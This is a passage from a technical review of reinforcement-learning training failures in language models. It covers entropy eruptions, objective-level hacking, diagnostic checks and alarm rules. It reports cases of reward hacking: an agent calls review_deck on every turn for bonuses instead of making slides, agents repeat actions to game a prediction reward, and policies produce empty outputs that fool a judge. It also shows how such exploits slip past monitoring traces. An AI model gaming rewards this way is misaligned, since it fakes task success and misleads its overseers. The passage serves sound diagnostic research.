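1. The agent learned the required format for actions. The share of valid actions rose quickly and leveled off, while entropy fell.
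2. Entropy jumped, and the reward often stagnated or dropped.
3. The agent's attempts became more varied, entropy subsided, and the policy concentrated on successful attempts again. The next eruption followed.

Li and colleagues trace the jumps to similarity between successful and failed attempts. The model's internal representations of the two overlap heavily, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can also make successful ones less likely. For a group of attempts, the average log-probability changes in proportion to

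Σ A_j c_j,

where A_j is the advantage of attempt j and c_j measures how closely its gradient aligns with those of the group. Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and an alignment of 0.2, while a failed one has −1 and 0.6. The sum is −0.4, so the attempts become less likely on average. Valid attempts were the policy's most likely outputs, so lowering their probability spreads probability over other text and raises entropy.

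In one model, failed attempts aligned with the rest of the group much more strongly just before an entropy eruption than after it. More varied attempts interfere with one another less, which would explain why entropy then subsides.

After some eruptions, repeated sentences and invented product features became more common, and they often persisted after entropy had fallen. Some attempts with these flaws still earned a reward, so training reinforced the flaws too. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter shopping agent's reward fell to zero.

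Li and colleagues added a training objective that teaches the model to distinguish tokens in successful attempts from those in failed ones. It made the eruptions milder and raised the failed shopping agent's success rate from 0% to 79.7%. This supports their explanation, though the extra objective might have stabilized training for other reasons.

An eruption can look like a numerical collapse on the entropy and reward curves. The mismatch trace could help distinguish them. If the mismatch stays flat while entropy jumps, rounding is an unlikely cause. If both rise, the order in which they rise may not identify the cause, because unusual text can also increase the mismatch.

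### Optimizing a distorted objective

Instability and exploitation can be hard to separate, even in principle. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that some instability comes from optimizing the wrong objective, even when the verifier is sound. In objective-level hacking, the training software gives some tokens too much or too little weight and the optimizer optimizes the distorted objective, whereas in ordinary reward hacking the verifier gives credit to the wrong responses.

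Let X be a token's contribution to the intended objective J. When the responses come from the sampler instead of the trainer's policy, the actual objective is approximately

J′ = J + Cov(X, μ/π_old),

with the covariance summed over tokens. Suppose the trainer gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and their contributions are +1 and −1. The intended objective is zero. If the sampler chooses the first token 55% of the time, the actual objective is 0.10. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from the mismatch.

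The formula shows that mismatch distorts the objective, but it does not show that following the distortion must make the mismatch worse. Dong and colleagues tested that in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model:

| Change to the objective | Effect on the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Add truncated importance sampling | Grew more slowly |
| Tighten the upper clipping limit from 1.28 to 1.2 | Grew faster |
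| Clip whole responses instead of tokens | No abnormal growth |
| Clip whole responses, but multiply the weight of tokens below 10% probability by 1.2, 2 or 3 | Growth returned, and was faster with larger multipliers |
| Clip whole responses, but multiply token weights by random numbers that average 1 | No abnormal growth |

The strongest evidence comes from deliberately changing token weights in a stable method. Even a 20% change made the mismatch grow, and validation performance deteriorated as well. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens had a similar effect, so the problem was not simply that training emphasized rare tokens.

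The random weights may have added little noise to the gradient, because independent random changes largely cancel over the thousands of tokens in a batch. The result may therefore not contradict Zhang and colleagues' view that gradient noise drives the mismatch, even though it seems to. The experiment shows that a consistent bias does more damage than this kind of randomness, but it doesn't rule out other sources of noise.

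In a 7-billion-parameter model without separate experts, the mismatch grew by about 2% over a comparable number of steps, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model. The two models were also trained on different data, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

Dong and colleagues also found that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training batches often failed to prevent another collapse. This makes it harder to diagnose exploration failure using rollbacks. If several resumed runs stall at the same point, the cause may be the same distorted objective rather than convergence.

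Objective-level hacking resembles exploitation because the optimizer is raising a quantity that nobody meant to raise. But that quantity is a distorted objective, which can rise while the logged training reward falls. This hacking can also happen when the verifier accepts no wrong answers, so tightening the verifier would not help.

Instability and exploitation may therefore share a mechanism, but engineers can detect the mismatch that causes this kind of distortion by comparing the sampler's and the trainer's logged probabilities, without a held-out verifier.

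## Practitioners' reports and a joint reading of the traces

An engineer with a failing run usually has only its log, and no second run with a known cause to compare it with. Verma's book describes work under those conditions in unusual detail. It covers runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, on two machines with eight GPUs each, and catalogues 21 kinds of failure.

### The catalogue

Six entries describe patterns in the traces:

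| Failure | Signs in the log | Usual steps | Verma's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, reward spread goes to zero, responses become identical, KL to the reference jumps | 20–50 | Equal upper and lower clipping limits |
| Advantage collapse | Reward spread goes to zero while the mean reward does not, and the gradient norm crashes | 30–80 | Unanimous groups |
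| Late collapse | About 80 stable steps, then a sudden breakdown | 80–200 | A constant learning rate while entropy falls |
| Repetition hacking | Reward holds or rises, KL rises, text turns into loops or nonsense, a separate judge's score falls | 50–150 | Rewards for surface features, with a weak KL penalty |
| Length bias | Median length climbs while accuracy levels off | 100–200 | Averaging the loss over all tokens |
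| Reference drift | Reward and KL keep rising while the held-out score falls | 100–300 | A KL penalty that is too weak |

Repetition hacking and reference drift produce similar score curves. They may be the same failure, because Verma explains reference drift as the policy moving away from its starting model by exploiting the reward.

The sign given for advantage collapse is too narrow because it leaves out batches in which every response fails and the mean reward is also zero.

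The remedy for length bias is also questionable. Verma recommends averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses don't dominate the update. But each token of a 900-token wrong answer then gets only a ninth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token wrong answer, which creates a new length bias in favor of long wrong answers.

Much of the catalogue draws on six successive runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. Verma attributes this collapse to the equal clipping limits. The second run didn't collapse, but it added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty at the same time, so it doesn't show that the clipping limits caused the first run's collapse.

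The evidence for late collapse has similar problems. Verma credits the sixth run's stability to a declining learning rate, but that run also changed the initial learning rate, the strength of Clip-Cov, the KL penalty and the turn limit. The fifth run, the catalogue's example of late collapse, broke down at steps 18 to 22 according to its summary, well before the 80 stable steps in the description. The sixth run stayed stable to step 146 but learned nothing, and Verma attributes the lack of learning to tasks beyond the model's ability.

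These runs show that the failures happen and what they can look like. A fall in entropy from 0.42 to 0.03, for example, is not ordinary noise. The runs are weaker evidence about causes, and they can't show how common each failure is.

They also can't settle small differences in accuracy. Verma estimates the number of runs needed in each arm of a comparison as

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. With σ at 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Verma applied this standard to earlier results in the book and retracted a claim, based on one seed, that 4-bit training matched 16-bit training.

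### Alarm lines

Verma suggests clipping the gradient norm at 1.0 and acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5. Verma reports that the warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The book presents these numbers as starting points, which seems right because even ten healthy runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

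A fixed entropy floor is hard to transfer between setups. The entropy of Verma's search agent started at 0.188 in the first version and drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 in a later, healthier version. A group of mixture-of-experts runs reached entropies between 2.68 and 3.84. Verma warns against comparing such values across tasks.

An alternative is to compare a run's entropy with its own earlier value. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares step 150 with step 10, using a cutoff of 0.50. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the compute. The paper also found that models with lower entropy before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it, with a rank correlation of +0.69 across 15 observations. It predicts that this ordering will hold for other models, but not that the specific cutoffs will.

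Thresholds for reward spread depend on how the software calculates it. Von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, treats the spread within groups as the most important GRPO metric and warns when it falls below 0.05. With pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, a mixed group has a spread of at least 0.33, so the average within-group spread drops below 0.05 only when at least 85% of groups are unanimous. If the spread is computed over the whole batch, as in newer Hugging Face versions, the warning triggers only when more than 99.75% of responses pass or more than 99.75% fail. An alarm based on the fraction of unanimous groups would be clearer.

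Von Csefalvay also treats a sudden drop in spread as a common sign of a shortcut, and a steady drift in length as almost always a sign of reward hacking. These claims are too strong, because in some experiments from earlier sections the spread narrowed during genuine learning, and reasoning grew longer as a model improved.

Combining traces should reduce false alarms. Under Verma's rule, low entropy alone triggers only a warning and a saved checkpoint. The run stops if entropy is low, reward spread is low and the held-out score hasn't improved.

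The published code for this rule has two weaknesses. It counts the held-out score as bad whenever the latest evaluation is no higher than the previous one. If accuracy is near 50% and truly rises by one point between evaluations, each on 500 new questions, the measured score would still be flat or lower about 38% of the time by chance alone.

The code also lets a run continue when the held-out score is falling but entropy is normal. Verma's written rules include stopping when KL jumps and the held-out score falls, but the code omits this rule. An exploit that leaves entropy normal could therefore continue without triggering a warning.

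### The change in strategy 15 steps earlier

Verma reports that an agent's behavior can change before its reward does. In four runs that normalized each part of the search agent's reward separately, the number of turns per task jumped, and the reward fell about 15 training steps later. Verma suggests raising an alarm when the number of turns reaches 1.5 times its usual level, then saving a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate or controlling entropy more tightly.

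The order of events is plausible, because the reward depends on what the agent does and a new habit may take time to spoil many answers. The size of the lead is less certain. According to the book's summaries, one of the four runs was unstable or crashed, one ran out of memory around step 213 without learning, and one had learned nothing by about step 250. It isn't clear how many of the four had a distinct fall in reward, which is needed to measure a 15-step lead. The book also doesn't report how often healthy runs cross the 1.5 line.

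An alarm triggered only by an increase in turns could also miss an exploit. In a different run, which Verma diagnosed as reward hacking, the agent was making only about one search per question by step 1,000. An alarm for large changes in either direction would be safer.

### Measurement faults that look like exploits

A training reward that rises while the held-out score falls is the classic sign of an exploit. But evaluation often differs from training in more than the verifier, and any of those differences can lower the held-out score.

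One such difference is the chat template, which wraps each prompt in markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If training and evaluation use different templates, the evaluation tests the model on input in an unfamiliar form. In Verma's catalogue, the sign is a high rate of badly formatted responses in evaluation and none in training, starting at step 1. This timing helps distinguish a template fault from an exploit, which usually takes time to spread. But the gap could widen as the model adapts to the training template, so a growing gap doesn't rule out a template fault. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the template with each run and using the same code to prepare prompts for training and evaluation.

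The held-out score can also fall when the verifier is sound, because the model has become worse. Verma describes agents that began reciting search results because the training software had included the tools' output in the loss, which trained the agents to imitate that output.

Answer extraction caused another false alarm by making a trained model look broken. Verma evaluated the model with a limit of 512 tokens, and the model's reasoning often used them all before it reached an answer. The evaluation software then searched the unfinished text for a number and took an intermediate result as the final answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, reasoning mode off and extraction only from the answer box, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original model 89.5%. The test had 200 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, and the 1-point difference suggests that the trained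 model was about as good as the original.

If evaluation uses a shorter length limit than training, the results could easily resemble an exploit. If responses grow longer during training, the fixed evaluation limit cuts off more of them at each checkpoint, so the held-out score falls while the training reward keeps rising.

Changing how the model generates its answers can even reverse a result. Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME exam before and after training:

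| Evaluation | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 points |
| Reasoning mode on | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 points |

The exam has only 30 problems, so the apparent gain is five problems. The loss is better supported because it is an average over several seeds. A team that switched evaluation modes partway through a run would see a large jump unrelated to any change in the policy.

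Small test sets also add noise. One version of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a trivia set and 55.6% on 500 questions from the same set. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points.

Verma hasn't resolved a discrepancy between two larger evaluations, of 500 questions each, that gave the same checkpoint overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall, from 26.8% to 19.9%, that Verma cites as evidence of reward hacking in the search agent. That fall is good evidence only if both scores came from the same evaluation procedure.

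### Causes and traces in one table

The table combines the practitioners' reports with the experiments in earlier sections. It assumes pass/fail rewards and a reasonably accurate held-out verifier.

| Cause | Training reward | Held-out verifier | Unanimous groups | Entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Rises, then levels off | Follows the reward | More, mainly all-pass | Falls | Either direction |
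| Overfitting | Rises | Follows on training prompts, lags on unseen ones | More all-pass on training prompts | Often falls | Either direction |
| Exploit | Rises or stays high | Levels off or falls | More all-pass as the exploit spreads | Either direction | May jump, fall or stay the same |
| Exploration failure | Levels off early | Levels off at the same time | More all-pass and all-fail | Falls early | Either direction |
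| Numerical destabilization | Usually falls | Falls too | Either direction | Usually jumps, sometimes collapses | Often grows first |
| Measurement fault | Unaffected | Low from the start, or changes with the evaluation | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, but may trigger the fault |

Exploits differ from the other training failures mainly in the two score columns. Several causes lower entropy, and most of them can make length rise or fall, so neither is a good place to start. The table describes typical runs with a single cause. When an exploit and a collapse occur together, the curves can match parts of several rows.

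### An order of checks

The most useful check is to score stored responses from an early and a late training step with the held-out verifier and compare the results with the training verifier's scores. Because both verifiers score the same text, differences in templates and decoding can't explain a gap between their scores. If the gap is wider at the late step, an exploit becomes likely. If the verifiers still agree but scores on a separate evaluation have fallen, the cause is more likely a measurement fault or overfitting, unless both verifiers miss the same errors.

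An engineer should also read some of the responses on which the verifiers disagree, because answer extraction can fail on stored text too. If 20 of these responses, chosen at random, are all wrong, then probably less than 14% of all the responses in dispute are correct.

The sampler and trainer probabilities come next, because a numerical fault can distort every other trace. Comparing them for the stored tokens takes little compute if the software saved the sampler's values. The comparison can also catch simpler faults, such as a bug Verma lists in which new weights never reached the sampler after it left a memory-saving mode. The trainer kept updating the policy, but the sampler kept using the old weights, so the reward never moved. From the reward curve alone, this would look like a policy that had stopped exploring.

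If the probabilities agree, the engineer can split the unanimous groups into all-pass and all-fail. The held-out verifier shows whether the all-pass groups contain correct answers or exploits. All-fail groups need more investigation, starting with whether the token limit is cutting off responses. In Verma's first attempt at a small arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every response. Later, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

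Training can still make progress when a large share of groups is unanimous. Verma describes a mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the loss was zero on 70% of steps, while the model kept learning from the rest. The held-out score is the measure for judging whether the remaining mixed groups are enough.

Entropy and length are most useful after these checks, once the general type of problem is clear and they can help explain it. An early fall in entropy supports a diagnosis of exploration failure if many prompts are all-fail. Von Csefalvay suggests comparing the rewards of truncated and finished responses, and checking whether length correlates with reward. The distribution of lengths can also be more informative than the mean, because a policy may learn that very short and very long responses both score well while the average length hardly changes.

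### Four invented runs

The numbers below are invented to show how the checks work. Each group has eight responses. The held-out verifier is assumed to be accurate, to score the same responses as the training verifier, and to accept none that the training verifier rejects.

| Invented run | Training reward | Held-out score | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.80 | 0.78 | Entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.15 |
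| Exploit | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.41 | Mean length falls from 900 to 250 tokens |
| Exploration failure | Flat near 0.55 | Flat near 0.55 | Entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.03, unanimous groups rise from 30% to 88% |
| Instability | Falls | Falls | Entropy rises from 0.3 to 2.5 after the mismatch starts to grow |

In the convergence run, at most 1 − 0.78/0.80 = 2.5% of accepted responses are exploits. Entropy has fallen by more than half, so an alarm set at half its starting value would fire, but one set at Verma's floor of 0.10 would not. The scores rule out a widespread exploit but don't prove convergence. A fifth of responses still fail, and an earlier checkpoint might solve some of the problems they get wrong. If many samples from that checkpoint solve no additional problems, convergence is the best explanation.

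In the exploit run, the share of accepted responses that are exploits rises from 1 − 0.62/0.80 = 22.5% to 1 − 0.41/0.92 = 55.4%. Exploits now make up 51% of all responses.

The length trace implies that the other 49% of responses, the ordinary ones, also became shorter. If they still averaged 900 tokens, the overall mean would be at least 441 tokens, even if every exploit contained no text, but the observed mean is 250. Logging length separately for responses that the held-out verifier accepts and rejects would show whether the model is also losing the reasoning it needs for correct answers.

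In the exploration-failure run, pass rates differ sharply between prompts, which the average score doesn't show. If the policy passed every prompt 55% of the time, only 1% of groups would be unanimous, but 88% are. With mixed groups passing about half the time, roughly 49% of all groups are all-pass and 39% are all-fail. The policy gets nearly the same result every time on most prompts, and it has narrowed without any gain in score.

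The all-fail problems may still have been too hard from the start. Verma's stopping rule would probably end the run, but an engineer should first sample an earlier checkpoint on those problems to look for solutions that the current policy has lost.

In the instability run, an entropy of 2.5 nats is like choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens, compared with 1.35 at the start. The text is probably becoming incoherent. Both scores fall, so a successful exploit is unlikely. The mismatch grew early, which points to a numerical fault, because a mismatch caused by strange text would normally appear after the text had changed. An oversized entropy bonus can also raise entropy, so the training settings are worth checking before the run restarts.

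### Reruns from one checkpoint

If several explanations remain after the checks, the engineer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem and change one thing at a time. Each rerun should restore the optimizer's state and use the same prompts in the same order.

| Change | Result that would support the suspected cause |
|---|---|
| None | The original failure returns |
| Stricter verifier | The held-out score stops falling, even if the training reward is lower |
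| Entropy bonus | Fewer groups are all-fail and the held-out score rises |
| More precise sampler | The mismatch stays small and both scores hold up |

Sampling alone can change when, or whether, a run fails, so without the unchanged rerun we couldn't tell whether a run that recovered under the new verifier would have recovered anyway. Rerunning from too late a checkpoint could also lead us to wrongly rule out the verifier as the cause. In Alam and Rastogi's scheduling experiment, correcting the reward helped after 10 updates but not after 30.

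Verma's seed formula suggests that one run per arm could detect a difference as large as the exploit run's 21-point fall, if scores vary by 5 points between seeds. But scores would vary much more if only some seeds collapsed, so two or three restarts of each kind seem a sensible minimum.

A rerun can rule out an explanation without identifying the right one. Verma's search agent broke down at step 1,302, and truncated responses seemed a possible cause. After Verma doubled the length limit, the run broke down again at step 1,416, so the original limit was not enough to explain the failure. Verma concluded that the reward design was responsible, but testing that would require changing the reward.

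The later date doesn't show that the longer limit helped either. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) points out that a run can appear to delay entropy collapse simply because it learns more slowly. Comparing the runs at the same training score, instead of the same step, avoids this mistake. If the verifier has changed, the matching score should come from a third scorer or from the original verifier applied to both runs.

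A trace also loses diagnostic value when training acts on it directly. Wang and colleagues relate reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Verma's second and third search agents received a bonus for entropy. With a small bonus, entropy still collapsed, and with a large one, the agents earned it by producing incoherent text. High entropy in such a run shows that the bonus is working, but not that the policy is exploring useful answers. The evidence in the entropy-bonus rerun therefore has to come from the held-out score and the all-fail groups.

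The same problem affects other traces. A length penalty can keep responses short while the policy continues to exploit the verifier. Some trainers discard unanimous groups and sample new prompts until the batch is full, which makes the unanimous fraction zero in every batch they train on. Logging the fraction before any groups are discarded preserves the information. If a team reruns training with the held-out verifier as the stricter verifier, its score becomes the training reward, so the team needs another independent scorer to judge whether the model has improved.

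## Case reports in which exploitation and collapse occur together

Reward exploitation and exploration collapse can cause each other, and the training curves then no longer match a single diagnosis. A policy may find an easy exploit and stop trying anything else. When a policy rarely succeeds, a minor part of the reward may come to dominate training. If the reward is the model's own confidence, narrowing its outputs is itself the exploit. In some published runs of these kinds, the usual warning signs were misleading.

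### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce business presentations. The agent has 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, writing an outline and generating a slide, and it can take up to 35 turns. A quality score combines automatic checks of the slides with a language model's grades. The reward for each action is the change it makes to this score, plus a bonus of 0.01 if the action succeeds. During training, a failed tool call carries a penalty of 1.0, and output that the software can't parse carries a penalty of 2.0.

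One tool, review_deck, reports on the current state of the slides. It always succeeds, even if there are no slides.

| Training steps | Mean reward | Lowest and highest reward | Test presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 and −0.750 | 70.8% (before training) |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 and −0.250 | 95.8% (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 and −0.063 | 0% (step 300) |
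| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375 and 0 | – |
| 500 onward | about −0.1 | −0.375 and 0 | 0% (step 1,000) |

At step 200, the agent completed 46 of 48 test presentations. At step 300 it completed none, and by step 1,000 it called review_deck on all 35 turns, made no slides and collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 in bonuses. The reward curve rose smoothly throughout. The useful policy received a training reward of about −0.6 and the useless one about −0.1, so an engineer choosing a checkpoint by that measure would have picked a useless one.

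This happens because of how the actions are rewarded. Suppose a successful call to create a slide receives a reward of 0.1 and a failed one receives -1.0. Creating a slide then has a higher expected reward than a review, which is guaranteed 0.01, only if the call fails less than about 8% of the time.

The group size of two made this worse, because two unequal rewards always give advantages of +1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces a response that wins by 0.01 as strongly as one that wins by 1.0.

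Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the high reward variance around step 300 for healthy diversity. When they ran that checkpoint, the agent took two productive actions and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. They concluded that the variance came from behavior left over from the original model. The highest rewards were exactly zero and came from successful reviews, not new slides.

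The range of rewards peaked at 0.81 while the agent was still improving, but was 0.69 even after the agent had stopped finishing presentations.

The level of the reward was a better clue than its variance. Successful work should earn positive rewards, but the reward curve leveled off just below zero, about where an agent that changes nothing would score. Counting how often the agent used each tool would have given an even better clue.

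### How repeated failure put a side reward in charge

In the slide run, the exploit came from a reward for doing nothing useful. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a case that starts with a shortage of successes. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise don't just sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The reward is 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, and episodes last up to 50 steps. To give the agents something to learn from before they succeed, Wang also rewarded them for predicting what they would observe next. A program scores each prediction, and the agent receives 0.1 times the change in score from the previous step. Increases and decreases offset each other over an episode, so the total can't exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward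 for success.

That small amount can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The example below uses invented rewards for four attempts at one task.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 10.06 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.57, +1.73 |
| All fail | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| All fail, with a prediction reward ten times smaller | 0.000, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

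If one attempt succeeds, the prediction reward hardly affects the advantages. If all fail, it determines them completely, and making it ten times smaller changes nothing. Write λ for the weight on the prediction reward, s_i for attempt i's prediction score and σ_s for the standard deviation of those scores. When every attempt fails,

A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − mean of s) / σ_s,

so λ cancels. This holds as long as the prediction rewards vary much more than anything else in the group, such as the small penalty for invalid actions.

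An agent can most easily predict the next observation by staying somewhere familiar and repeating the same action. It then completes fewer tasks, so more groups consist entirely of failures. This gives the prediction reward more influence, which reinforces the repetition.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalization collapsed. In the main runs, success reached zero at step 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 85 for the 4-billion one and step 65 for the 8-billion one. By the end, the agents predicted perfectly and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with the largest advantages between 7 and 9 each time. (These are larger than in the example because Wang's software normalizes over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values at once.)

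The collapsed agents looked well behaved if judged only by how often they took invalid actions. In a replay of 12 episodes, 0.5% of the smallest model's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy model of the same size. But it visited only 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

Wang then changed parts of the setup separately in the 4-billion-parameter model:

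| Setup | Tasks completed late in training |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual normalization | 1.0% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Same, dropping groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Random noise with the same variance as the prediction reward | 23.4% |

These experiments strongly suggest that the normalization was necessary for the collapse. The ordinary run had the same early failures but did not collapse, so failed exploration allowed the side reward to take over but did not cause the collapse by itself. Noise hurt training badly but never left the agent stuck at zero, probably because an agent can't learn to earn more of a random reward. Most of these results come from one run each, though the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is far too large for evaluation noise to explain.

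Collapse can also occur without groups in which every attempt fails. In WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit, the prediction reward kept success near 1% on a small catalog, where ordinary training reached 60.4%. The collapse depends on the task rewards varying little compared with the side reward.

The usual comparison of scores would not reveal this exploit. Success is worth 10, so the total training reward should fall from about 3, when 30% of episodes succeed, to about 0 as the agent gives up on tasks. The task checker is sound, so a held-out verifier would give the same results. With both scores falling, the run looks more like numerical destabilization than cheating.

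Counting unanimous groups would not reveal it either. Small differences in the prediction reward make the total reward vary within each failed group, so a monitor for advantage collapse would show a learning signal in nearly every group. Wang measured the share of groups in which every attempt failed *the task*. In a run with groups of eight, this share rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.00 and stayed there. Computing the unanimous fraction from the task reward alone would give the same warning in other runs with several reward components.

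Entropy was an unreliable sign of collapse. It fell before the collapse, then recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 nats while success stayed at zero. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.095 nats while performance remained good, and in another it reached 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

Wang therefore combined three conditions into a rule that raises an alarm when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum. The rule flagged all three collapses in its test set 13 to 73 steps before they happened, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. This is promising, but the rule was never tested on several later collapses, and two of its conditions are specific to this exploit.

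### Rewards made from the model's own confidence

Some methods dispense with the verifier and reward the model for being confident, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. One version gives a response of T tokens the reward

r = −(1/T) Σ H_t,

where H_t is the entropy at token t. The training reward is then the entropy trace with its sign reversed, at least if the log averages entropy in the same way. Reading the two curves together adds nothing. The argument behind the impossibility result also still applies, because the model's confidence doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

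*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* compared four confidence rewards with ordinary test-based rewards, using 6,753 programming problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The confidence rewards did well at first. The token-entropy run reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by step 30, compared with 15.4% for the test-based run by step 100. The confidence runs later leveled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

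In the main comparison, average output length under the confidence rewards fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With test-based rewards, it was still about 5,300 at step 100. In other runs, outputs grew to the limit of 8,192 tokens.

Longer and shorter responses can both have lower average entropy. Suppose a 1,000-token response averages 0.5 nats per token. Adding 7,000 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.07. A 200-token response of very predictable text could have the same average. Both would receive the same reward, so other features of training must determine which one the policy moves toward.

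The study's appendix links the direction of the change in length to the number of responses per prompt. With token entropy as the reward, 16 responses per prompt led to outputs of about 8,100 tokens, while 8 or 12 led to fewer than 1,400. This link is doubtful because the main comparison also used 16 responses and reports short outputs under what appear to be the same settings. Differences between runs may matter as much as the number of responses. Adding a KL penalty to the 16-response setup produced outputs of about 1,040 tokens, but accuracy ended at 12.7%, compared with 13.9% without the penalty, so monitoring only for excessive length would have made the penalty look successful.

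Agreement between responses can replace confidence in single tokens. In majority voting, a response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this narrows the policy. If the majority answer has probability p, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives it the probability

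p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, applying the formula three times raises the majority answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. A real update moves the probability only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so a wrong majority answer becomes dominant just as a right one does.

He and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched training with true answers on three benchmarks. Later, the voting reward kept rising while validation accuracy fell, and entropy dropped faster than in the run with true answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

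Tuning changed when these runs degraded but rarely prevented the degradation, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all tokens favors short responses, because 100 tokens at 99% each give a reward of 0.37, while 500 tokens give 0.007. Rewards based on entropy often led to repetitive padding instead.

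A saturated reward did not always damage the model. When He and colleagues trained on only 32 problems, the responses soon agreed almost completely, yet the model didn't collapse in 600 steps. With 512 problems, it collapsed under all three random seeds. The model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point in KL divergence. He and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted a few problems without changing its general behavior. Training on 32 problems even improved performance on a separate competition exam when nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong.

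Average accuracy can also hide the narrowing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which pass@1 stayed flat or rose while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

### Judges that accepted an empty response

A policy trained with a flawed judge can end up producing only empty outputs. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment in which a language model judged answers to MATH problems as right or wrong. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and became stuck there within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

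An empty response brings length and entropy close to zero. If the judge always accepts it, all responses in a group also get the same reward. Verma's first software-repair run showed similar traces, with responses of about four tokens, but Verma blamed the clipping limits. The training reward helps separate the two explanations because it stays high if the judge accepts empty responses and drops if the judge rejects them. Sending the judge a few empty responses before training would catch this flaw and takes almost no compute.

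The ten runs differed only in their random seeds, so a single clean rerun is weak evidence that a remedy works. If half of all runs collapse, a rerun without any fix would still be clean half the time. Five clean reruns in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time.

The experimenters fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings known to fool it, and repeated the training with ten seeds. The average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judges prevented all eight such collapses across two datasets. However, a new search found strings that still fooled these judges 8.75–31% of the time.

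### Limits on reconstructing the order

| Order of events | Training reward | Score from a sound check | Entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit takes over and the policy narrows | Rises | May rise before it falls | Usually falls late in the takeover | Depends on the exploit |
| Repeated failure puts a side reward in charge | Falls if success is worth much more | Falls with the training reward | Falls, then may recover | Episodes may reach the limit |
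| Confidence is the reward | Rises | Often rises, then falls | Falls by design | Very short or at the limit |

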